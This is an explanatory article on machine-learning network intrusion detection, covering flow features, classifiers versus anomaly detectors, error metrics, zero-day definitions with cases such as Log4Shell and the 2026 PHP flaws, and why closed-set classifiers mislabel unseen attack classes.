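# Why classifiers mislabel new attacks, and how anomaly detectors respond to zero-day threats

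## How attack detectors learn from data

An intrusion detection system is a device or program that monitors a computer or network for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. Researchers now build most of these systems with machine learning, fitting a model to records of past activity instead of writing every rule by hand. Most of the research concerns network traffic. The choice of records strongly affects how a model handles new kinds of attack, including zero-day attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities that the vendor or the public does not yet know about. A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and can only return one of those labels. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can react to an attack that nobody has labelled. However, it also raises alarms over harmless activity that is unusual and misses attacks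 that resemble ordinary use.

### From a connection to a row of numbers

Data cross a network in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses and other delivery details, and usually a payload, which is the content. A detector can inspect every packet, but on a fast network the volume is overwhelming, and encryption hides the payload. Many systems therefore work on summaries of flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting these summaries, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that identify the program or service at each end) and the transport protocol. In the standard, these five properties identify one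 direction of a conversation. Some intrusion datasets keep the two directions separate and others merge them into a single entry, as Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) explain in *Network Intrusion Datasets*.

Suppose a laptop fetches a web page. Thirty-six packets pass in a little under a second, and software on the router counts them and writes one row:

| Destination port | Duration (ms) | Packets sent | Packets received | Bytes sent | Bytes received |
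|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 443 | 840 | 14 | 22 | 2,100 | 24,600 |

The numbers are invented, but the columns are standard. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) presents public datasets that include all six. These datasets add timing columns, such as the average gap between packets, to an earlier set of 43. Machine-learning researchers call each column a feature.

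The row contains nothing from the web page itself, which is why flow-based detection works on encrypted traffic. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) points out that flow statistics are well suited to detecting a basic flooding attack, which sends many packets in one direction within a short time. But an exploit hidden in the text of a single request may leave a row much like the one above. Password guessing is also hard to detect from a single connection, because one failed login is unremarkable and only the repetition reveals the attack. No learning method can detect an attack that none of the columns register, so dataset designers add features that span several connections. The dataset behind UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, a contest task from 1999, has a column for the number of connections to the same host in the past two seconds, and others,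 drawn from packet contents, for things like failed logins.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature is a hand-written description of a known attack. Snort, an early open-source detector, compares packets with a database of these patterns. Rimmer and colleagues give the example of a web request containing the path of a Linux server's password file. Signatures are accurate on the attacks they describe but have trouble with variations. Those written to match payloads are also of little use when the payload is encrypted.

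A supervised classifier derives its own patterns from examples. Its training data consist of rows like the one above, each labelled as benign or with the name of an attack. The known classes are the categories that have labelled examples in the training data. Researchers often create the labels by launching attacks themselves in a laboratory, then marking flows according to the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that this procedure mislabels some entries.

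The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, software feeds it a batch of labelled rows, measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Afterwards, the parameters stay fixed and the classifier assigns labels to new rows.

A neural-network classifier does this by computing one raw score for each known class, called a logit. Take a model with three classes that computes logits of 2 for benign, 1 for flooding and 0 for password guessing. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, which makes them hard to read. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

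softmax value of class k = exp(logit of class k) / sum of exp(logit) over all known classes

Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns benign, the class with the largest value, and that value, 0.67, is its confidence. The usual measure of error in training, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. The error is 0.41 if the flow was benign and 1.41 if it was a flood, so training changes the parameters more when the correct class received a low value.

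The most common anomaly detectors in this field train only on normal activity and score each new row by how far it departs from that activity. In its survey of earlier methods, *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest designs, which averages the benign training rows into a central point and uses a row's distance from that point as its score. In theory, such a detector should do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, since it has trained on neither. But it cannot tell a new attack from a new kind of benign traffic, and Wilkie and colleagues consider the resulting false alarms bad enough to make such detectors unsuitable for practical use. Their verdict is harsher than industry practice suggests. According to Rimmer and colleagues, commercial products very rarely run anomaly detection alone,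 but they do combine it with misuse detection, which looks for known attacks using signatures or classifiers.

Profiling normal behaviour is an older idea than most of the machine learning now applied to it. In 1980 James Anderson suggested that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' actions, could reveal misuse, according to the timeline in Pearson's *A Historical Perspective*. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, first presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987, described a general system that keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new audit records with it, updates it, and reports whatever does not fit. Researchers began trying machine learning on the problem in the 1990s, and the 1999 contest gave them a shared dataset of about five million labelled training connections from a simulated US Air Force network. The training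 data had 24 attack types and the test data added another 14, so the benchmark included unseen attacks from the start. The dataset was still the most used in the papers covered by Chou and Jiang's 2020 survey, *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection*, with 46 papers using it. Operators were slower to adopt machine learning, and Goldschmidt and Chudá report that only a fraction of real-world monitoring teams relied on it in the early 2020s.

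### Thresholds and error rates

An anomaly score is only a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system raises an alarm. That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose a detector has scored ten connections, five of them attacks:

| Connection | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Score | 95 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 66 | 52 | 47 | 39 | 21 | 12 |
| Truth | attack | attack | benign | attack | attack | benign | benign | attack | benign | benign |

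With the threshold at 60, connections A to E raise alarms. These include four of the five attacks, so the detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is 80%. The other alarm, C, is one of the five benign connections, so the false positive rate is 20%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is also 80%, but only because half the connections in this example are attacks. Attacks are far rarer in real traffic, so precision is lower there.

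Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 85, the false alarm disappears and the detection rate falls to 40%. At 38, the detector catches every attack, including H, and also flags three benign connections.

Any single pair of detection and false positive rates depends on the threshold, so researchers often report a figure that covers all thresholds. One such figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. In this example, the five attacks and five benign connections form 25 pairs. A and B each score higher than all five benign connections, D and E each score higher than all except C, and H scores higher than only I and J. The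 attack therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate attacks as more normal than benign traffic.

FPR@95, a harsher measure, is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacks. With five attacks, that means catching all of them, so the threshold has to go below H's score of 39. Connections C, F and G then raise false alarms, and FPR@95 is 60%. The same ten scores give an AUROC that looks respectable and a false positive rate that no security team could accept, entirely because one attack looks fairly normal. New attacks may well be the ones that look normal, so it is worth checking which figure a paper reports.

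### What "unsupervised" means

Papers on anomaly detection usually sort methods by the labels available in training, but they use the terms inconsistently. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) clearly distinguishes two settings. In the unsupervised setting, there is a single dataset containing anomalies that nobody has identified. In the semi-supervised setting, the training data contain only normal examples, and anomalies appear later, in testing or use. Older work calls this setting one-class classification, a term with a single meaning. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the use of "semi-supervised" for normal-only training "confusing terminology", and reserves the word for training on unlabelled data mixed with some labelled normal and anomalous examples.

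In network security, most detectors called "unsupervised" are one-class detectors, which train only on benign traffic. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, observe that the typical unsupervised set-up assumes such training data. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, describe unsupervised detection as learning without labels, but also say that training a network detector requires data containing only benign traffic. Somebody has to establish that the traffic is benign. On a benchmark, researchers use the labels to discard the attack rows and train on the rest. Labels can also be used after training. Nkashama and colleagues choose each detector's threshold on a fifth of the test data, picking the value that gives the best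 F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate), which can't be calculated without knowing which rows are attacks.

Training on a true unlabelled mixture is harder, because the model may treat any attacks in it as normal activity. This can easily happen on a live network, where an intrusion may already be under way when recording starts, or an attacker may plant traffic so that later attacks pass as routine. Kamiguchi and Nishio cite a 2023 report by Nokia, the network equipment maker, that put infections at about 0.1% of connected devices a month, and at 2% a month in residential networks.

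In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), the F1 score of one neural-network detector, DSEBM, fell from 93% to 78% when attacks made up 12% of the training data. Attacks could reach that share even at the lower infection rates Nokia reports, because Nokia counts devices, and a single infected device taking part in a flood can produce an enormous number of flows.

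Kamiguchi and Nishio's remedy exploits the tendency of infections to cluster in a few places. Each network gateway trains its own copy of the detector on local traffic and sends only the changes in its parameters to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. After a warm-up period, the server sorts the gateways into two groups by their updates and leaves out the group further from the shared model. In a representative test with contaminated data, the method reached an F1 score of 0.969 on one dataset, 0.004 below a reference trained without contamination, and 0.823 on another, where the best earlier method scored 0.586. It needs no labels for training, but it assumes that most gateways are clean. If an infection had already spread to the majority, the server could exclude the clean gateways instead.

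## What is new in a zero-day attack

Security professionals call an attack "zero-day" when it exploits a new vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware. Many machine-learning papers apply the term to any attack class missing from the training data, even when the flaw behind it has been public for years. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became public in 2014, yet researchers have since withheld Heartbleed attacks from training data to stand in for a zero-day. Success on such a test is evidence about unseen classes, but how well it carries over to attacks through unknown flaws depends on what those attacks look like in the data.

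### Defining a zero-day

Security sources also define "zero-day" differently from one another. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) counts an attack as zero-day if it exploits a vulnerability before that vulnerability becomes public. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* counts a vulnerability as zero-day until somebody publicly releases a fix. *An Empirical Analysis of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Disclosed by the Zero Day Initiative* (Shet and Alsmadi, 2025) defines zero-day vulnerabilities as flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them or has a patch, but it applies the term more loosely. The 415 flaws it studies came through a programme that rewards researchers for reporting flaws privately, and they can include flaws that nobody has exploited in an attack.

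Bilge and Dumitras also measured how long zero-day attacks last before disclosure. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company, and had records of the files downloaded by 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities, then searched the records for copies downloaded before the vulnerabilities were disclosed. They found 18 vulnerabilities that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months.

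Eighteen cases is a small sample, and the method only finds attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Still, the results show how far labels can lag behind attacks. Anyone who recorded activity on an affected network during those months and labelled the attacks they knew about would probably have labelled the zero-day attack benign.

### Four kinds of novelty

People call at least four things new. An unknown vulnerability is new to the people who would have to fix it or defend against it. An unseen class is a type of attack missing from a particular classifier's training data, so the same attack can be unseen for one company's model but not for another's. A variant is an altered version of an attack that the classifier has trained on, such as password guessing at a tenth of the usual speed. The classifier already has the right label for it, but the data looks different from the training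 examples. Finally, normal activity can change without any attacker, as when a company installs backup software and large transfers begin at two in the morning.

An attack that exploits a new vulnerability often doesn't look new. Suppose a criminal takes over thousands of cameras through a flaw that nobody else knows about and uses them to flood a website. At the website, the traffic looks like any other flood, and a classifier trained on floods may well label it correctly. New exploits for a known flaw can also produce traffic unlike any earlier attack through it. Attackers write such exploits once the flaw is public, sometimes by studying the patch, as Bilge and Dumitras note. And an intruder who logs in with a stolen password needs no software flaw, but may then copy files that the account's owner has never opened.

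### What the incident records show

In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) examined what was new in real incidents. They follow NIST, the US standards agency, in defining a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. They collected 42 incidents covering four years from vulnerability databases and security companies' reports, and identified the root cause and route of attack for each. They judged that the vulnerabilities were new but the attackers' methods and goals were mostly familiar.

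They then added two larger collections. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies such flaws, had 380 records from 2014 to 2025, and the website ZERO-DAY.cz had 892 going back to 2006. The lists overlap heavily, so the three together contain 937 unique vulnerabilities. ChatGPT first sorted them by type, and the researchers then checked every label by hand. Memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program alter its own memory in ways its programmers never intended, accounts for 268 of Google's 380 records, or about 71%. Flaws in logic or design make up another 19%. Hardware flaws account for almost 17% of the 42 incidents but do not appear in the larger collections.

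Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that many claims of zero-day detection are overstated. They argue that machine-learning detectors look for unusual behaviour, while a real zero-day attack only has to exploit an unknown flaw and may behave normally. They would prefer to focus on finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

The researchers are right about the terminology, because catching a class of flood attack withheld from training does not show that a detector can catch an attack through an unknown flaw. Their evidence about behaviour is much weaker. The two large collections list only vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, so every record was bound to contain one, and only the 42 incidents provide evidence of where the novelty lay. For those incidents, the researchers classified written descriptions and did not examine traffic or system logs.

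They also confuse what is familiar to security analysts with what is ordinary for the machine under attack. Intruders have opened command shells on other people's computers for decades, so an analyst would find nothing new in it. But an anomaly detector compares a machine with its own past, so opening a shell is unusual for a web server that has never done it before.

At least one real zero-day was found through an unusual request. Amazon runs decoy servers, known as honeypots, to attract attackers. According to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, the honeypots recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix systems before the flaw was public. Amazon investigated further and found an "anomalous payload", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes it, that was aimed at an undocumented part of a Cisco network access product and exploited another unknown flaw. The same request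 would be harder to find in a working company's traffic, because a decoy has no legitimate users and nearly everything that reaches it is suspicious.

### Log4Shell and Heartbleed

Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in 2021, is the main example in Jibunoh and colleagues' argument. It was in Log4j, a component that Java programs use to write logs. If a log entry contained text in a certain format, Log4j would contact an address given in that text and could load and run code from it. An attacker only had to send a server text that it would log. Attackers had long tried to run code on other people's servers, but doing it through a logging tool was new.

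The flaw existed for more than eight years before disclosure. An intrusion detector monitors activity, and a flaw that nobody is exploiting produces none, so Jibunoh and colleagues are unfair to fault machine-learning detectors for not reporting it in that time. It is fairer to ask whether a detector would have caught an exploit. In flow statistics, the opening request could look like an ordinary web visit, though a detector that reads packet contents might pick up the strange text. The server then opens a connection to an address the attacker chose. That connection would stand out on a server that normally connects only to its own database, but it might not on one that contacts hundreds of outside addresses a day.

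Heartbleed is a better example of an attack that can look statistically normal. A client sends a short message that overstates its length, and the server's reply includes whatever lies next in its memory, possibly passwords or encryption keys. The attacker runs no code on the server, so there is no later behaviour to detect. Web servers also routinely answer small requests with larger replies. Jibunoh and colleagues list Heartbleed among attacks that often look statistically normal, which is plausible for a single request, although they did not measure it. An attacker who repeats the request thousands of times to collect more memory would be easier to notice.

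### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers patched two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history. A developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody had a working way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use it to run code, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The flaws' identifiers leaked on 20 October, the day before the patch.

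Amazon traced the first attacks to four days before the patch (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, infers that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. These early attacks count as zero-day attacks under Bilge and Dumitras's definition, because the flaws were not yet public, and under RAND's, because no patch was out. Any definition that requires the vendor to be unaware of the flaws would exclude them, because PHP's maintainers had known about the flaws for over two months.

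*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches. GreyNoise's network of sensors recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts between 21 and 28 October (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). None of these was a zero-day attack in the strict sense, but they were as new to a classifier trained in September as the attempts before the patches, because its training data held no examples of either.

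OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attacks on a small security firm's decoy servers, in which the requests contained a field that had not appeared there in the previous six weeks. A detector that had learned which fields normally occur could have flagged it, but flow statistics do not include such fields. The field also belongs to a standard PHP feature for tracking uploads, so it would be routine on some real websites.

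GreyNoise recorded its first successful break-in on 28 October, on one of its deliberately vulnerable sensors. The attacker sent nearly 6 megabytes in 17 seconds. The web server then started a command shell, which connected back to the attacker's address. On a site that accepts photographs, a transfer of that size could look like an ordinary upload. The shell is far more suspicious, but only software that monitors processes on the machine would detect it. A network detector would have to rely on the outgoing connection.

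Attackers also broke into real systems. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, as of 27 October, the full extent was unclear and the feared mass exploitation had not happened.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) covers a batch of November fixes, including one for an incomplete repair of the October flaws. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw that reopens much the same route. An attack through it would combine a newly found vulnerability with a variant of a known attack, and a classifier retrained on October's attacks might recognise it.

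### AI and the supply of unknown flaws

AI systems are now finding many vulnerabilities, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other widely used software. The flaws include a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg.

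The PHP Foundation had its code scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026 and has since added an OpenAI tool for checking reports and exploits. Its security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and the October release. The team also reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. It attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research.

AI can also make a neglected bug dangerous. Whittaker recounts that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, which stayed unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted to this episode and to other flaws that AI discovered.

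These tools could in principle make zero-day attacks rarer, because defenders who find and patch flaws leave fewer unknown ones. However, attackers can search with similar tools, and disclosing a flaw can also lead to more attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks through a vulnerability increased between 2 and 100,000 times once it became public. More discoveries will therefore probably mean more periods like late October 2026, when a flaw is public, many servers remain unpatched, and classifiers have no examples of the attack.

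### What a classifier and an anomaly detector can each notice

Neither kind of model has information about when a vulnerability became public, so the table sorts attacks by whether the classifier has trained on their class and whether the recorded features look unusual for that machine or network. The same attack can move from one cell to another when the features change.

| | Unusual against normal activity | Ordinary against normal activity |
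|--|--|--|
| **Class known to the classifier** | A flood like those in the training data. The classifier can name it, and the anomaly detector can raise an alarm. | Slow password guessing, one attempt per connection. The classifier may recognise it if some features span many connections. The anomaly detector probably misses it. |
| **Class new to the classifier** | A PHP exploit that makes a web server start a shell. The classifier returns a known label, possibly benign. The anomaly detector can raise an alarm if its features cover processes or outgoing connections. | A single Heartbleed request to a busy web server. The classifier probably returns benign, and the anomaly detector probably misses it too. |

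## Why a closed-set classifier gives every input a known label

A closed-set classifier is a model that must assign every input to one of its known classes. Most machine-learning intrusion detectors have been of this kind. Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks*, found that the majority of the techniques they reviewed assume, usually without saying so, that every class in use also appears in the training data. The argument that such a model will mislabel a new kind of attack has four premises:

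1. The classifier returns the known class with the highest score, so "none of these" is not an available answer.
2. Softmax values estimate the probability of a class given the input and given that the input belongs to a known class. For an unseen class, that condition is false.
3. Training rewards separating the known classes and leaves the function unconstrained where there are no data.
4. The regions that the classifier assigns to known classes nevertheless cover every possible input.

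The classifier therefore gives an attack of an unseen class a known label. Premise 1 alone proves this. The rest of the argument explains why the scores may not show that the label is wrong, and which known label the attack will get.

### No label for "none of these"

A classifier with three known classes has only three possible outputs, so it gives every input one of those labels, even an input that belongs to none of the classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives examples from an image classifier trained on a thousand categories. It labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball" and a fish from outside its categories "hammerhead shark".

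Adding a class called "other" and filling it with miscellaneous examples only partly solves the problem. Bendale and Boult accept that this works for unwanted categories that developers can already collect, but nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown. In security, some of those examples would have to come from attacks that don't exist yet. Rudd and colleagues add that covering the feature space with counterexamples becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

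### The condition hidden in softmax

A softmax value of 0.9 for flooding means a 90% chance that the connection is a flood only on the assumption that the connection belongs to a known class. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) includes this assumption as the condition y ∈ F in p(y | x, y ∈ F), where x is the input, y its class and F the set of familiar classes. The values always sum to one across F, which leaves no probability for any class outside it.

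Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, show how this produces high scores for poor matches. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(class | input, known) = P(class and known | input) / P(known | input)

Suppose that, given everything there is to know about a connection, there is a 90% chance that it belongs to an unseen class, a 9% chance that it is a flood and a 1% chance that it belongs to another known class. The classifier divides the 0.09 for flooding by the 0.1 total for known classes, so it should report flooding at 0.9. These figures come from Hsu and colleagues and are applied here to network traffic. The calculation is correct, since flooding is nine times as likely as all the other known classes together, but it gives the probability of flooding only among known classes, which is not what a security team would ask for.

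Better training on the same data can't fix this, because even a perfect estimate of the conditional probability would still be 0.9. The team needs the numerator or the denominator separately, but Hsu and colleagues point out that there is "no principled way" to learn either without examples from outside the known classes. Their network is designed to approximate both anyway, but its structure encourages the separation without guaranteeing it.

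The same problem affects detectors that only decide between "benign" and "attack". According to Wilkie and colleagues, the usual training method treats P(attack | input, known class) as equal to P(attack | input), but the two differ for new attack classes. If a traffic pattern was always benign in the training data, P(attack | input, known class) is close to zero. If a new attack produces the same pattern, P(attack | input) is higher, and nobody can work out from the training data how much higher.

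### What training leaves open

Cross-entropy, the error that training reduces, depends only on the classifier's outputs for the training rows, so two functions that agree on those rows have the same error even if they disagree everywhere else. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler functions, but a simple function can still be wrong about inputs unlike any in the data. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem describe the estimated probability as "unregulated and unstable" wherever training data are absent.

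Training also gives the model no reason to learn what would set a new class apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this their central criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network that learns to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck", because its task did not require it to learn how dogs differ from vehicles. To test this, the researchers trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs overlapped heavily with the cats in the network's learned features. A score based on distance from the training images in those features separated the dogs from the known classes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of only 0.537.

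A network trained on only three classes has fewer distinctions to learn than one trained on many, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They trained a simple linear classifier on each network's features, using labelled examples of both known and new images. A real detector would not have labelled examples of the new images, yet even with them this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. The networks had lost some of the information that distinguished the new images before they computed any logits.

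The final step can lose more information. Each logit is a weighted sum of the network's features, and training gives weights near zero to features that don't help to recognise the class. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with one ImageNet class. It compares 40 genuine images of the class with the images from outside the known categories that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The logits were hard to tell apart, averaging 8.96 for the genuine images and 8.14 for the others. A score that also used the features before weighting averaged 0.65 and 0.37 respectively. In this case, the network's features contained evidence of novelty that the logits mostly left out, but one class picked as an illustration doesn't show how often this happens.

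### A worked example

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how the premises combine. It has two features, the packet rate *a* and the number of ports contacted *b*, both rescaled so that zero is typical of benign traffic. It computes these logits:

- benign: 3
- flood: 2*a*
- scan: 2*b*

A scan is an attacker's search for open ports. In the training data, benign connections cluster around (*a*, *b*) = (0, 0), floods around (3, 0) and scans around (0, 3). The classifier labels all three centres correctly, with confidence of 0.91 for benign and 0.95 for each attack. It returns "benign" when *a* and *b* are both below 1.5. Otherwise, it returns "flood" if *a* is greater and "scan" if *b* is greater.

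Now suppose that three attacks of unseen classes arrive:

| Position (*a*, *b*) | Logits: benign, flood, scan | Label | Confidence |
|--|--|--|--|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 3, 0.4, 0.2 | benign | 0.88 |
| (9, 2) | 3, 18, 4 | flood | above 0.9999 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 8, 8 | flood or scan | 0.50 |

The attack at (0.2, 0.1) sits among the benign connections. These two features barely distinguish it from them, so a better learning method would not help much, though better features might. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the equivalent problem in image recognition the "familiarity trap", in which categories very similar to the training categories tend to get a familiar label with high confidence.

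The attack at (9, 2) is far from both the benign traffic and the floods. But the flood logit rises with *a* without limit, so the classifier labels this attack a flood with more confidence than it labels a typical flood. At (4, 4) the flood and scan logits tie, and the software picks one by an arbitrary rule, such as the order in which the classes are stored. The benign value there is only 0.003, so the classifier rates the connection as almost certainly an attack, with flood and scan equally likely.

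Now suppose we add a third feature *c*, the number of bytes leaving the network, again with zero as the typical value. If *c* varies in the same way for benign traffic, floods and scans, it doesn't help separate them, so training gives it a weight of zero in all three logits. An intruder then copies out a large database over one long connection, at an ordinary packet rate and through a single port. The connection has *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 50. Its logits are 3, 0 and 0, and the classifier returns benign at 0.91, exactly as it does for a connection with all three features at zero. It would return the same answer if *c* were 5,000.

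If *c* had been zero in every training row, no row would have changed its weights, and they would have stayed at the small random values that networks usually start with. The label would then depend on those values. A weight of 0.1 in the flood logit would add 5 for this connection and change the answer to "flood" at 0.88, while a weight of −0.1 would leave it benign. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe a related problem in trained networks, where an unusually large feature value can overwhelm a small weight and produce a high score for the wrong class.

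The constant benign logit is a simplification, but a connection does often look benign because it has none of the familiar features of an attack. This may make intrusion detection harder than image recognition. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that image classifiers react to new objects mainly because familiar features are missing, and hardly at all because new features are present. In one of their tests, images of known classes strongly activated about ten of the network's features on average, and images of new classes only about six. A picture with none of the familiar features of a cat, a truck or an aeroplane will therefore tend to have low logits for all three, whereas a connection with none of the familiar features of an attack can still look like a typical member of the benign class.

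### Regions without outer edges

A row with two features is a point on a plane, and a row with forty features is a point in a forty-dimensional space. The classifier can compute a highest score at any point, so its classes divide up the entire space, including regions with no training rows. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) criticizes both softmax networks and support vector machines for this. A support vector machine is an older method that, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a flat boundary, so every point on one side gets the same label, however far it is from the boundary.

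A closed-set classifier can mislabel a new class even when that class is easy to spot. Dietterich and Guyer give an example from the classic iris measurements, with versicolor and virginica as the known classes and setosa as the new one. Setosa petals are much shorter than those of either known species, so anyone looking at a plot would notice them at once. But versicolor petals are generally shorter than virginica petals, so a classifier that separates the two by petal length will place the setosa flowers far inside versicolor's region and label them versicolor.

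Decision trees work differently from networks but have the same fault. A tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. In the traffic example, it might first test whether *a* is above 1.5 and, if so, label the input "flood". Otherwise it tests whether *b* is above 1.5 and labels the input "scan" if it is and "benign" if not. These tests divide the space into boxes, and the tree gives every input in a box the same class probabilities, which are the shares of each class among the training rows in that box. If the flood box contains 198 floods and 2 benign connections from the training data, the tree gives any later input in that box a 0.99 probability of being a flood.

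Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* that the outermost boxes extend over the rest of the space, so they include every unfamiliar input. This tree labels (9, 2) a flood with 0.99 confidence, and would do the same for (9,000, 2). It also labels (4, 4) a flood, but only because it splits on *a* first. The tree never splits on *c*, because *c* doesn't help separate the known classes, so it labels the stolen database benign.

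A random forest averages the answers of many trees, each grown on a different sample of the training rows. The trees place their cuts at different points, which smooths the boundaries between known classes. Standard trees place every cut between values that occur in the training data. Beyond the largest of those values there are no more cuts, so the forest's average stops changing. Dey and colleagues show that networks built from ReLUs, the most common type of unit, also divide the space into pieces and compute a linear function on each. As with trees, the outer pieces extend to infinity, but there the logits can keep growing with distance, which is how confidence becomes so high far from the data.

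Some forests avoid the extreme scores. *The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) describes a type of forest that allows for further cuts between a new point and the training data. The further away the point is, the more likely such a cut becomes, and the prediction moves back towards the prior, the probabilities assigned to the classes before looking at the input. This is more sensible, but the forest still has to return a label. If the prior matches the share of each class in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, the forest will label an attack far from all the training data as benign.

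### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure how much unfamiliar territory a classifier claims. They use "open space" for the part of the input space that is far from any known data. Their reasoning is that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there, so every label, known or unknown, should count as equally likely. They define the open space risk of a class as a ratio of volumes:

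open space risk = volume of open space given the label / total volume given the label

Because some regions are infinite, they measure both volumes inside a large ball that contains the training examples of the class. For the two-feature example, a square makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose *a* and *b* each run from 0 to 10, and a point is near the flood data if it lies within 1 unit of (3, 0). The classifier labels an area of 48.9 as flood, and only 1.6 of that is near the data, so the open space risk is 97%. If *a* and *b* run to 100 instead, the risk is 99.97%. The benign region ends at 1.5 in both directions, so its risk is only 65% in either square, counting points within 1 unit of (0, 0) as near the benign data. However, adding *c* turns the benign region into a column of unlimited height, and its risk also approaches 100% as the range of *c* grows.

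Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none. A model could reduce its open space risk almost to nothing by recognising only inputs nearly identical to its training examples, but it would then reject most ordinary floods. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define the task as minimising a weighted sum of open space risk and error on the training data.

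Open space risk depends on what counts as far from the training data and on how large a space one considers. It treats all volume alike, whether or not any traffic falls there. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one possible definition and note that it leaves out how frequent each class is and how serious different mistakes are. It also doesn't account for the attack at (0.2, 0.1), which lies close to the training data, so a classifier could have almost no open space risk and still miss every attack that resembles normal use.

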